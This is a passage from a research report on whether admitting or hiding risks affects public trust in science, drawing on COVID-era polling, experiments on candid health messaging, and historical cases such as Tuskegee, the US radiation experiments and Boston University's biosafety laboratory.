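| October 2023 to October 2024 | +5 | Morens's emails, suspension of EcoHealth | Presidential campaign |
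| October 2024 to October 2025 | −1 | EcoHealth barred from funding, the White House page | Cuts to research, new health leadership |

Bahry holds that the scientific establishment broke the public's trust by dismissing a laboratory leak too early, and that it is making that trust harder to repair by not admitting the mistake. He cites the *Lancet* letter, the "Proximal Origin" paper and a period when Facebook removed posts suggesting that the virus had been modified in a laboratory. According to an opinion piece published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, people already distrusted scientists because of the unresolved argument over the H5N1 experiments and the lack of openness from scientists such as Daszak, and that distrust led them to the laboratory theory.

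The disclosures coincide with only one part of the decline. Republican confidence had already fallen 8 of its 22 points by November 2020, when most of the facts were still private. It fell the other 14 over the next year, when the first large batch of disclosures came out. The messages in which the lead author of "Proximal Origin" took an escape seriously came out in July 2023, and the emails in which Morens described evading records requests came out in 2024. Both were much stronger evidence of concealment than anything released in 2021, but Republican confidence hardly moved. The people most likely to be upset may already have lost confidence, or may have assumed the worst long before the documents confirmed it. The disclosures can account for at most 14 of the 22 points, and only if vaccines, mandates and the change of president account for none.

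Answers to another Pew question suggest that the true figure is well below 14. The share of Republicans who think science has had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 70% in January 2019 to 57% in February 2021 and 55% in November 2021. It fell only two points in those last nine months, even though Andersen's email, the grant records and DEFUSE were released during that time. It then dropped to 47% by October 2023, and Democrats' share fell by seven points over the same two years, which none of the three explanations predicts. The question is about science rather than scientists, so the trend may not match the table exactly.

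A weaker version of the argument about candor has better support. In a February 2023 survey of 1,638 adults, described by Lupia and colleagues, 84% were confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information, but 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organization running the study. People seem to expect scientists to withhold such findings. If so, learning of another example might confirm what they already thought without lowering their opinion of scientists much further.

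In August 2024, forty-one biologists, virologists and physicians argued in the *Journal of Virology* that "the lab leak narrative fuels mistrust in science and public health infrastructures". Michael Hiltzik, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist who supports their position, quotes this claim and adds that attacks on scientists threaten to drive promising researchers out of the field.

Attacks on individual scientists are real, but there is less evidence that the origin debate lowered trust in scientists generally. In May 2020, 54% of Americans thought the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, within weeks of Pew's highest reading of confidence in scientists. Later figures fit the claim better, since the belief peaked in early 2023, confidence reached its lowest point that year, and both have since partly reversed. But these are only a few readings, and distrust could have produced the belief as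 easily as the belief produced distrust. In the experiments, which can distinguish between these explanations, a story about a laboratory origin changed what people believed about the virus but had no detectable effect on their support for scientific progress.

Neither experiment tested an accusation that a named scientist had lied, whereas politicians accused Fauci of lying for years. Such a sustained campaign might do damage that a single news extract cannot. Opinion of Fauci himself was settled early. Rasmussen found that 40% of likely voters in June 2021 thought he had told the truth about funding gain-of-function research, and 36% thought so in May 2026. That four-point drop, over five years of hearings, leaks and declassified papers, is about as much as two polls of this size can differ by chance.

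**Quarrels over lockdowns, masks and vaccines** are the explanation that best fits the timing. The restrictions began in the spring of 2020, the argument over vaccine mandates peaked in 2021, and Republican confidence stopped falling at about the time most of the rules went away. This explanation also fits the party pattern, because Republicans objected to the rules more. It is the only one of the three that explains why school principals lost so much support. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication who worked on the analysis with Lupia, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from science and not to the science itself. Someone who opposes regulation has a reason to dislike a finding that would lead to it.

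Views about scientists in politics changed as this would predict. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates fell from 60% in 2019 and early 2020 to 48% in September 2022. By October 2024, 64% of Republicans wanted them to stay out. In 2022, 60% of Americans also said changes in health guidance confused them. Jamieson thinks scientists lost some trust by failing to warn people that new research might change the advice. That was also a failure of candor, though milder than hiding emails, and it concerned rules that affected everyone's daily life.

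The match in timing is still only a correlation. Researchers could not assign lockdowns at random, and the politicians and news programs that attacked the rules also promoted the laboratory theory, often to the same audience and with Fauci as the target of both. Bolsen's laboratory article affected people's views of masks, which suggests that each dispute intensified the other.

Trust in health institutions can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with the origin of the virus. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults conducted in March 2026 by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had fallen sharply in the first year of the agency's new leadership.

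### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the disclosures by comparing people who learned of the emails, the late grant report or DEFUSE with similar people who did not. Psychologists have run many experiments on admitting and hiding risks, but those use other cases. Pew's surveys are too far apart to separate the effect of the disclosures from that of other events. The disclosures, the vaccines and the mandates all came between the November 2020 and December 2021 surveys, so any of them could have caused the drop in trust.

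Confidence in scientists is also only part of what matters for dual-use research, and support for science in general has held up better. Pew found in October 2025 that 84% of Americans thought government investment in scientific research was worthwhile, up from 78% two years earlier, with Republicans accounting for most of the rise. Seventy-six percent of Republicans held this view, eleven points more than had confidence in scientists. So some Republicans who doubt that scientists act in the public interest still support government funding for research. Pew's question didn't mention danger, though, and someone who supports funding cancer research may feel differently about altering a virus.

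## Does hiding a risk cost more trust than admitting it?

Psychologists can test the effects of candor in small experiments, though nobody can rerun the origin debate with the emails and grant reports public from the start. They can give one group a frank account of a vaccine or a power plant and another group a rosier one, then ask both whom they trust and what they would accept. The results are less favorable to candor than opinion surveys, in which large majorities say they want it.

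### What people say they want

*Signaling the trustworthiness of science* (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, 2019) reports a telephone survey of 1,253 American adults, conducted for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, on what matters to people when they decide whether to believe a scientific finding. Complete openness about data and methods mattered to 68%, disclosure of who funded the work to 63%, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. The response rate was only 7%, and people who agree to a long call about science may care more about it than people who refuse.

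The question also leaves open whether disclosure would raise or lower someone's trust. A reader who learns that a chemical company paid for a study of its own product may decide not to believe the study, in which case disclosure mattered to her but lowered her trust.

In *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, Cumyn, Ménard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 366 adults in Quebec in the fall of 2023 about researchers' use of medical records. More than half had not known that researchers might be using their records. After interviewers explained that this could happen without a patient's knowledge or consent, 76% said access to information would increase their trust.

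These people were predicting how they would react to information they had not seen, minutes after learning that others might be using their records without telling them. It would be odd to answer that more information would make no difference. In the 2017 survey on DURC, people who read about the research became less confident that laboratories stored engineered viruses securely. People can want to know more about a risk and still become more worried when they learn about it.

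People's explanations of their own distrust are also hard to take at face value. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of this group, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt key information was missing. They may have been right, but people who already doubted the vaccines were likely to find fault with whatever officials told them, and their answers cannot show whether clearer and fuller information would have changed their minds.

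### Telling people the drawbacks

In the best-known experiments on this subject, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned more than 13,000 people, about half of them American and half Danish, to read different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*). Some descriptions gave specific facts, either favorable or unfavorable to the vaccine, and others were vague and reassuring.

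People who read the unfavorable facts were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not raise willingness either, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a later British study, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns give examples of the wording. A frank message might admit that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable". They judged that the frank messages reduced willingness barely more than the vague ones did.

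A frank message can raise trust while lowering acceptance. People who learn that the vaccine is worse than they had hoped have a reason to refuse it, but the authorities' willingness to admit this is a reason to believe what they say next. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitancy of this kind rests on reasons, so officials can still discuss those reasons and explain why the vaccine may be worth having. That is fair, but people who refuse the vaccine remain unprotected, however good their reasons.

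A well-made sales pitch that hides a drawback can win support, though empty reassurance may not. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts from official sources with balanced versions of the same texts. The balanced versions gave the costs as well as the benefits, stated how good the evidence was and what remained uncertain, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance.

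The first experiment, in April 2021, involved 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of the balanced text at 5.39 on average and that of the persuasive text, from the National Health Service website, at 5.28, a difference small enough to be chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ either.

The second experiment concerned a proposed nuclear power plant, a much closer parallel to a virus laboratory because people do not choose individually whether to be exposed to it. This time readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power significantly more strongly. They seem to have discounted the persuasive text, but not enough, because it gave them reasons to want the plant and none to oppose it.

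Candor may not always be the best strategy, since a company that wants approval for one plant this year may do better with a sales pitch.

Kerr and colleagues also asked people for their opinions before they read anything. In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who were initially neutral or hostile. It also provoked less anger and fewer mental counterarguments among vaccine skeptics. The persuasive version gained more trust only among the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, who trusted both versions highly. An organization that tests a frank message on its own supporters will tend to conclude that frankness does not help.

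### Open data and honest scientists

Telling the public about a particular drawback is different from announcing a general policy of openness, which a laboratory can do before it has any bad news to share.

Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2018) tested this with GM crops in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions*. The study had 1,097 participants. Some read a press release about a new soybean from either a company called Virens or a university's agriculture department, both invented by the researchers. In one version, the organization vaguely pledged to make "wise decisions" and take responsibility for results, in words borrowed from a real company. In the other, it promised to register its studies in advance, publish its data and explain its methods of analysis. Other participants read a release from the real company Monsanto, and a control group read about a baseball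 conference.

The promise of openness raised the organization's credibility slightly, with a standardized effect of 0.09, or roughly four or five points on the 100-point scale. By the same calculation, being a university instead of a company raised it by about seven. Openness also made readers a little less skeptical of the researchers, but it had no detectable effect on how competent they seemed or how much they seemed to care about the public. Existing attitudes to GM food accounted for about 27% of the variation in credibility ratings, while open practices accounted for less than 1%. This fits the idea that people's opinion of a technology affects their opinion of everyone connected with it.

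Part of the reason may be that people think scientists already work this way. Toward the end of the experiment, 48% of participants wrongly said that scientists are usually required to post their data publicly. An organization is unlikely to get much credit for promising something that half its audience thinks is already required.

Openness can still improve the research itself. Landrum and colleagues cite a comparison of large clinical trials from before and after 2000, when NIH began requiring researchers to register what they planned to measure. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration probably made those trials much more trustworthy, but there is no reason to think that the public noticed.

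Seyd and colleagues compared openness with other qualities by having people choose between imaginary scientific advisers presented in pairs. They measured how much more often people chose an adviser with a given quality than one without it.

| Comparison between two scientific advisers | Gap in how often people trusted them |
|---|---|
| Work of high quality or low quality | 27 points |
| Sticks to the evidence or adjusts decisions to suit politicians | 21 |
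| Very much in touch with ordinary life or out of touch | 14 |
| Very concerned about ordinary people or not very concerned | 13 |
| Always or rarely admits when evidence contradicts past claims | 12 |
| Publishes all data or none | 10 |

Candor and transparency both affect trust, but neither dominates. If the effects are additive, a scientist who does excellent work but publishes none of her data and rarely admits a mistake would score 27 points, compared with 22 for a completely open scientist whose work is poor.

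However, the experiment told people how good each scientist's work was, which the neighbor of a real laboratory never learns. She has to guess, and a refusal to show data or admit mistakes is one of her few clues. Outside the experiment, then, secrecy probably loses a scientist some of the 27 points for quality as well as the 10 for transparency. Critics in the origin debate also questioned scientists' independence, accusing them of serving their funders as well as of hiding things. If Seyd's results apply, the accusation of serving funders does more damage.

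### When the forecast turns out to be wrong

Scientists are often unsure about a risk, but officials tend to avoid admitting this because they worry that people will ignore advice that might be wrong. The experiments suggest that this worry has some basis, but that overconfidence causes its own problems later.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on scientific projections about COVID-19. Emphasizing the uncertainty in a projection reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down could raise support for policies in the short term, but trust could fall if scientists later had to reverse the projection. Criticism of the science from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans, presumably because people did not expect it from Democrats.

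To compare how much trust is lost by hiding a risk and by admitting it, researchers have to show the same people an announcement and then the disappointing news. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) did this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, with 328 British adults in November 2020, before the real vaccine results were widely known. Half imagined an official confirming on the news that a vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The others imagined an official who said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and only hoped that infections would fall. All then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

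At first the two groups trusted their official equally, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement. The resulting gap was 0.34 standard deviations, which is modest but about four times as large as the difference between the two vaccine texts in Kerr's first experiment. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the group that had heard the confident announcement.

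The true figure of 40% lay outside the cautious official's range too, but people forgave him more readily. This suggests that admitting doubt protects a speaker even when he underestimates how much doubt he should have. We can't tell from the experiment which part of his announcement made people more forgiving, because he also sounded more hesitant about everything else.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea on December 22, 2020, with 2,165 British adults. They varied only whether the estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness came with a range and, in some versions, an explanation of why there was a range. Adding the range did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. The version with an explanation slightly lowered perceived safety, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, perhaps because it mentioned that side effects might emerge later.

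Participants then read an update in which the vaccine had performed at the worst end of the range. People who had seen a range for effectiveness were significantly more willing to get vaccinated after the update than those who had seen a single figure. The difference for safety was in the same direction but fell just short of significance. There was little evidence that the range protected people's opinions of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and the researchers did not ask whether participants still trusted the manufacturer. There is therefore some evidence that giving a range helps, but less than the idea's popularity among scientists might suggest.

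Admitting uncertainty affects people differently. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, started from the hypothesis that people whose beliefs the evidence supports will trust that evidence less when it is presented as uncertain. This would explain why the strongest supporters of vaccination in Kerr's study slightly preferred the persuasive text.

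Expressing more doubt than the evidence justifies is not candid either. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a web page stating that vaccines do not cause autism with one claiming that studies had not ruled out a link, although a large body of research has found none. CIDRAP's *Words matter*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, describes an experiment in the journal *Science* in which 2,989 American adults read the old page, the new page or neither. Those who read the new page rated vaccines as riskier, were less inclined to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The University of Copenhagen (2026), which had researchers on the team, concludes that subtle changes in language can affect how people see both vaccines and the authorities.

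The change was not very subtle, though, because the new page also claimed that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, in effect accusing officials of burying evidence. The accusation appeared on a government agency's own site, so readers may have taken it as a confession. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the exaggerated doubt from that of the accusation. It does show that official talk of uncertainty and past neglect can reduce trust in an agency, and that sounding open about doubts isn't enough to earn trust.

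### Owning up and being caught

Admitting an error is harder than admitting uncertainty beforehand, but there is some evidence that the public rewards it too. Seyd and colleagues found a 12-point advantage for advisers who always admit when the evidence has turned against them, which suggests as much. The psychologists Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer tested this more directly in 2021. In their two experiments, a researcher who criticized their own work and planned to improve it seemed more trustworthy than one who did not.

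Jamieson and colleagues think that one of the more effective ways for scientists to show the integrity of science is to recount how evidence changed their minds. The "Proximal Origin" paper could have done this in March 2020 with a paragraph on why its lead author had changed his mind. That paragraph would have produced some alarming headlines, but it would also have left much less for a House subcommittee to reveal in 2023.

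Journals use the word "retraction" both when researchers withdraw a paper over an honest mistake and when an investigation finds that they faked data. Jamieson and colleagues point out that this may discourage honest researchers from admitting mistakes. They also object to the term "conflict of interest", which implies that a relationship has corrupted the research when the researcher may only be disclosing that it exists.

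None of this compares people who own up with people who are exposed by someone else. Lawyers have long believed that it is better to tell the jury about a client's criminal record before the prosecutor does, and experiments with mock juries have generally supported this. Psychologists call the tactic "stealing thunder". Its advantage can disappear when the other side points out that the lawyer mentioned the record only to reduce its impact. By that logic, a laboratory that reports an accident the day before a newspaper does will get little credit for admitting it.

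Mock trial results fit the earlier worked example of the woman living near a laboratory, who asked how often a candid laboratory and a secretive one would each behave in a certain way. A laboratory that hides problems would never volunteer an accident that nobody was about to discover, so volunteering one is strong evidence of candor. But almost any laboratory would admit to an accident that was about to become public, so that admission is weak evidence. The timing of a disclosure may therefore matter as much as its content.

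### Why an institution might still keep quiet

Admitting a risk can reduce current support for taking it but preserve trust for later. In terms of public opinion alone, whether admitting it is worthwhile depends on how likely the public is to find out anyway.

Suppose a laboratory would certainly lose 4 points of public support by reporting an accident. By hiding it, the laboratory would lose nothing if nobody found out and 12 points if somebody did. (The numbers are invented.) On average, hiding the accident would lose less support if the chance of exposure were below one in three. The experiments suggest that admitting an uncertainty or making a general commitment to openness often loses little support, and that disclosing bad facts loses more. They provide much less evidence about the loss when concealment is exposed, because the official in Batteux's experiment was only overconfident.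 Participants had no reason to think he had knowingly concealed the disappointing research, and they would probably have been less forgiving if they had thought so.

This calculation makes hiding look more attractive than it is for the public, since the people who decide bear only part of the harm. A director who expects to retire in five years has little reason to worry about documents that come out in ten. Other laboratories are also harmed if distrust of one virologist spreads to others, as Eiser and White found it does among doctors. Candor also earns little trust while things go well. In Slovic's nuclear plant study, people gave managers little credit for not withholding information. Stedtnitz and colleagues compare admitting uncertainty to an insurance policy. People often underinsure against rare disasters, and an institution can be expected to do the same with its reputation.

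### Do these results apply to pathogen research?

The experiments covered vaccines, crops, nuclear power and fictional advisers, but none dealt with altering viruses, so their results may not apply to that research.

A person who reads that a vaccine has side effects can use that information to decline it, which may be why she thinks better of the officials who disclosed it. If she reads about an accident at a nearby laboratory, she can only worry or object. Candor might therefore raise her trust in the laboratory less than it did in Petersen's experiments, and reduce her acceptance more. The nuclear power experiment also involved a risk that readers couldn't decline, and it was the one in which the one-sided text won more support.

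The uncertainty is also of the kind people seem to mind most. According to earlier reviews summarized by Stedtnitz and colleagues, people mind uncertainty least when it comes from limited data and is given as a range of numbers, and most when experts disagree. Virologists cannot offer a range such as 50% to 70% for the chance that an altered flu virus will escape and spread, because estimates depend on assumptions that other scientists reject. An honest account would have to admit that experts disagree about both the danger and the benefits, and people may react badly to that even from a scientist they regard as honest.

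The size of the possible harm matters too. The safety update in the British experiment raised the reported rate of serious side effects from 2 to 6 in 10,000, and 36% of those who had seen only the first figure said the new one was what they had expected. People would probably be less calm if they learned that a laboratory accident capable of starting a pandemic had been three times as likely as the laboratory's managers had claimed.

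But balanced messages did best with people who were neutral or skeptical, and the neutral group is large on virus research. More than half of likely voters in May 2026 were unfamiliar with gain-of-function research. If they resemble the neutral participants in Kerr's experiments, they should trust a frank account more than a promotional one. The 2017 survey on DURC suggests that many of them would also like the research less after reading a frank account. Scientists who favor such research would then face the same trade-off between trust and acceptance as Petersen's health officials, with more acceptance to lose.

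Most of these experiments used sources with no party affiliation or political opponents, and Kerr's texts did not name their authors. An admission by NIH about a virus experiment would reach most people through politicians and commentators who had already decided what it meant. Morens's emails and Andersen's private doubts reached the public that way, though neither man volunteered them. If one side treats an admission as honesty and the other treats it as proof of guilt, it may not have the average effect that researchers measure in online surveys.

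The experiments are also very short. Batteux's participants imagined a week passing between the announcement and the bad news, and Stedtnitz's answered some questions about their backgrounds in between. Changes in trust within a single online session are a poor guide to what residents near a laboratory will think years after learning that its managers lied to them.

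## How long does mistrust last after a hidden program is exposed?

Evidence about how trust changes over years has to come from real programs, and most left little that is usable. Nobody measured opinion before the secret came out, because pollsters did not know there was anything to ask. In the four cases below, either researchers later measured something or public bodies had to make a decision. Three involved withheld facts. The fourth was a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city argued about the research openly before most of it began.

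### Tuskegee

From 1932 to 1972, doctors from the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men, most of them poor, around Tuskegee, Alabama. About two thirds of the men had syphilis, and the doctors wanted to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They told the men they had "bad blood" and let them think they were receiving treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from consulting anyone else.

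Other physicians could read about the work in medical journals, but the men did not know its purpose. The public learned of it only in 1972, when Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story, and the government then stopped the study. According to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), by that time 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, 40 of their wives had caught it, and 19 of their children had been born with it.

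In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tried to measure how the 1972 news of the Tuskegee study affected people who had never been in it. They reasoned that the news would matter most to people who identified with the victims, namely older Black men, especially those living closest to Tuskegee. They compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men of the same age, before and after the news, and checked whether the gap between the groups grew more in places nearer to Tuskegee. They then repeated the comparison with Black women in place of white men.

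This design rules out many other explanations. A new hospital in Georgia would have helped Black women and white men too, so it would not have changed the gap. A national trend among Black men would have been as strong in Michigan as in Alabama. Any remaining rival explanation would have to be something else that affected older Black men in particular, began around 1972 and was stronger near Tuskegee.

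Alsan and Wanamaker found that after news of the Tuskegee study broke, older Black men had 1.0 to 1.3 fewer contacts with doctors per year for every 680 kilometers closer they lived to Tuskegee, a fall of 20 to 30 percent from their earlier average. They were also less likely to enter a hospital but stayed longer when they did, which suggests that they had waited until they were sicker. Poorer and less educated men, who had most in common with the victims, changed their behavior most. Deaths from chronic diseases rose by roughly 5 to 9 percent for every 810 kilometers closer. By this estimate, the news reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 percent of the gap between them and white men in 1980.

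The same pattern did not appear in doctor visits among Black women, white men or children. It also did not appear in Black men's dental visits or deaths from violence, which mistrust of doctors would probably not change much.

Other checks were less reassuring. Alsan and Wanamaker repeated the analysis of doctor visits 49 times, each time pretending that the study had taken place in a different state. Tuskegee produced a larger effect than 92 percent of these false locations, so about four produced an effect at least as large. Among men in the South alone, the effect on visits was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The main analysis also left out Los Angeles and San Francisco, which held most of the West's Black population, because distance from Tuskegee did not seem to predict much there. The results held up when Alsan and Wanamaker included both cities by replacing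 distance with the share of a place's Black migrants who had come from Alabama.

Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reanalyzed the question. He thought it plausible that the Tuskegee study had caused mistrust, but concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker's analysis relied on "unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods" and offered no credible evidence of higher mortality. The estimate for deaths is harder to believe than the one for mistrust because it requires both that men avoided doctors because of the news and that doctors in the 1970s could have saved many of them. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research in which a new community health center cut deaths among local adults by at most 2 percent, but their own estimates of the harm from the news are considerably larger.

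Their data also give the best available answer on how long the mistrust lasted. The drop in doctor visits lasted at least until 1977, when their data on visits end. The difference in deaths was still there in 1987, after which the AIDS epidemic would have confused the comparison. In a 1998 survey, suspicion of doctors among Black men was 9 to 12 percentage points higher for roughly every 680 kilometers closer they lived to Tuskegee, according to a passage from the paper quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*. But they used only one year of that survey, so it cannot show when the mistrust began.

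A newer study extends the effect to nearly fifty years, on weaker evidence. In *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that COVID-19 vaccination in counties with many Black residents started behind and gradually caught up, but more slowly near Tuskegee. Baggett (2024), in *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, reports that the lag applied within 750 miles of the town. She adds that the researchers found no such effect around Tulsa, Oklahoma, the site of a 1921 massacre of Black residents, and that they attributed the difference to the federal government having had no part in the massacre.

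About 60 percent of US counties lie within 750 miles of Tuskegee, so "near" covers most of the eastern half of the country. Hou and colleagues also note that vaccination rates were lower closer to Tuskegee whatever a county's racial makeup. They examined how counties had voted, which should help, but it is hard to separate the memory of one study from the other reasons Southerners were slow to get vaccinated.

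### Do people remember the study?

The Tuskegee Legacy Project, a research team that grew out of a 1994 bioethics conference, examined whether people know about the Tuskegee syphilis study, as one might expect if it explains present-day mistrust. The team telephoned 1,162 Black, white and Puerto Rican adults in Baltimore, New York and San Juan. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reported that only 11.5% of Black respondents could identify the study in their own words, compared with 6.3% of white and 2.9% of Puerto Rican respondents. When interviewers mentioned it by name, 37% of Black respondents clearly recognized it. The team concluded that detailed knowledge of the study was unlikely to have a widespread influence.

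The project also measured people's willingness to take part in medical research and, using the Guinea Pig Fear Factor Scale, their misgivings about it (Claudio 2007, *Environmental Justice*). Black, Hispanic and white respondents were about equally willing, although Black respondents were more afraid. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* analyzed surveys from 2011 to 2021 and found a modest gap, with 58% of Black and 65% of white participants willing to join a study that required them to take a medicine.

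These results and Alsan and Wanamaker's may both be right. It is easy to say yes to an interviewer, while seeing a doctor takes a day off work and some trust in the doctor. The two teams also studied separate decisions, one about joining research and the other about getting ordinary medical care. The Legacy Project interviewed people decades later in cities far from Alabama, and some of the men most affected by the news would have died by then.

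People can also pick up a fear of doctors without learning where it came from. A man whose father stopped seeing doctors in 1972 may avoid them too without ever having heard of Tuskegee. But someone else who has never heard of it may be wary because of how a doctor treated him last year. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* quotes the claim by some commentators that the Tuskegee study is "the singular reason" for Black Americans' distrust of medicine. Its introduction also points out that participation depends partly on whether anyone tells people about a study. A hospital that blames a fifty-year-old scandal for low participation can easily overlook that it never invited its Black patients to take part.

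### The radiation experiments

Between 1944 and 1974, the US government sponsored thousands of experiments that exposed people to radiation, and sometimes deliberately released radioactive material into the environment. In one series in the 1940s, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it, and few if any of the patients understood what they were being given. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits, so national security was not the only reason for secrecy.

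A congressional subcommittee described many of the experiments in 1986, but few people noticed. The reaction was much stronger in November 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* named some of the plutonium patients. In January 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, according to the Department of Energy's *Building public trust*, the administration's response to the committee's work. He also ordered federal agencies to search their files.

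The committee heard more than 200 public witnesses and collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records. Its 925-page report, published in October 1995, made 18 recommendations on opening records, protecting research subjects and compensating victims. The committee wanted the records made public in the National Archives and the CIA's files independently reviewed. The Department of Energy reported that the administration had adopted most of the recommendations, gone further on a few and rejected a few others. Officials also changed the rules that had kept documents secret for years longer than necessary.

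The committee judged that the "physical harm from the radiation is probably less than the damage" from the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public, as quoted by AIP (1995), a physics organization. It had heard a great deal of testimony before reaching that view, but people who travel to a hearing are more likely than others to feel wronged. It was also comparing two harms that have no common unit, and it cautioned that its estimate of the radiation harm was based on the information available.

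No one seems to have surveyed the public or the subjects' families before and after the disclosures. The administration called its response *Building Public Trust*, but it does not seem to have measured whether trust increased. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can open its records decades later and change its rules, but it provides almost no evidence of how the public reacts.

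### Boston University's laboratory

In 2003 Boston University won federal money for a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, where scientists study diseases such as Ebola. The site was in Boston's South End, and more than 25,000 people live within a mile of it. The mayor and the governor welcomed the plan, but local resistance was strong, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*.

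While the university was seeking approval, three of its researchers caught tularemia in an existing laboratory nearby. This bacterial disease does not spread from person to person, but it can kill 30 to 60 percent of untreated patients when it infects the lungs. The researchers thought they were working with a weakened vaccine strain that had never been known to make people ill. M. Anita Barry, who ran disease control for the city's health commission, explained in her *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers* (2005) that their stock from the University of Nebraska also contained a dangerous strain. Two researchers fell ill in May 2004 and the third in September, and all three recovered.

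On October 28, test results showed that something was wrong. The university told the state on November 9 and the city a day later, although Fox News reported that state law required notice within 24 hours. The public did not hear about it until January 18, 2005, ten weeks after the state did. The Federation of American Scientists says this was because the disease cannot spread between people, and Barry agreed that the outbreak had never put the general public at risk.

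That was a reasonable answer to whether the neighbors were in danger. But they were also deciding whether to accept a far more dangerous laboratory run by the same university, and CIDRAP's *Rabbit blood suspected in Boston tularemia cases* reported that hearings on it were under way. Health Care Renewal (2005), a blog on health care management, pointed out that the university's environmental filing for the new laboratory claimed a perfect record of protecting workers from infection, and that the university had not corrected it. The filing dated from the summer of 2004, before anyone had diagnosed the first two cases, so the claim may have been honest at the time, but by November the university knew it was wrong.

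The investigation also gave residents reasons to doubt the university's competence. Only eight of the 25 researchers who told Barry's team that they counted bacterial colonies always did so inside a safety cabinet. Nobody tested whether the bacteria in a shipment were the ones the laboratory had ordered. The university's biosafety committee could not make researchers follow the rules, and Barry thought that better monitoring of staff illness might have prevented the third infection. According to the Boston Globe's *Probe cites lag before BU lab work was halted* (2005), an internal inquiry concluded that the senior scientist, Peter Rice, had waited at least a month too long to halt the work. Rice defended his decisions.

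The university promised more training and unannounced safety inspections. The city went further and wrote its own rules on tracking illness among laboratory workers. *Disease surveillance in Boston biological research laboratories* (Barry, Gunn and Pendarvis, 2006) describes these rules. Kittredge reported in *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny* that the infections had drawn attention back to the planned laboratory.

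Residents then sued over the state's approval of the project, and in 2006 a judge found that the environmental review had not properly considered a less crowded site or the release of a contagious germ. The state's highest court agreed in 2007. NIH, which was paying for most of the building, drafted a new risk assessment, but a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged it neither sound nor credible. NIH completed another in 2012, and a federal judge accepted it the next year. Boston's health commission approved level 4 work in December 2017, and the first such research began in 2018, about fifteen years after the grant.

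This case comes closest to showing that withholding information changed acceptance of a pathogen laboratory, but it is hard to say how much of the delay non-disclosure caused. Opponents had organized before they knew about the infections, and the judges ruled on the crowded site and on contagious diseases, which tularemia is not. Nobody polled the South End before and after January 2005. The episode did give opponents a documented case in which the university gave an untrue assurance about its own safety and left it uncorrected during the hearings. If the university had announced the infections in November, it would have faced the same lawsuits but could have argued more convincingly that it would report the next accident.

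### Cambridge in 1976

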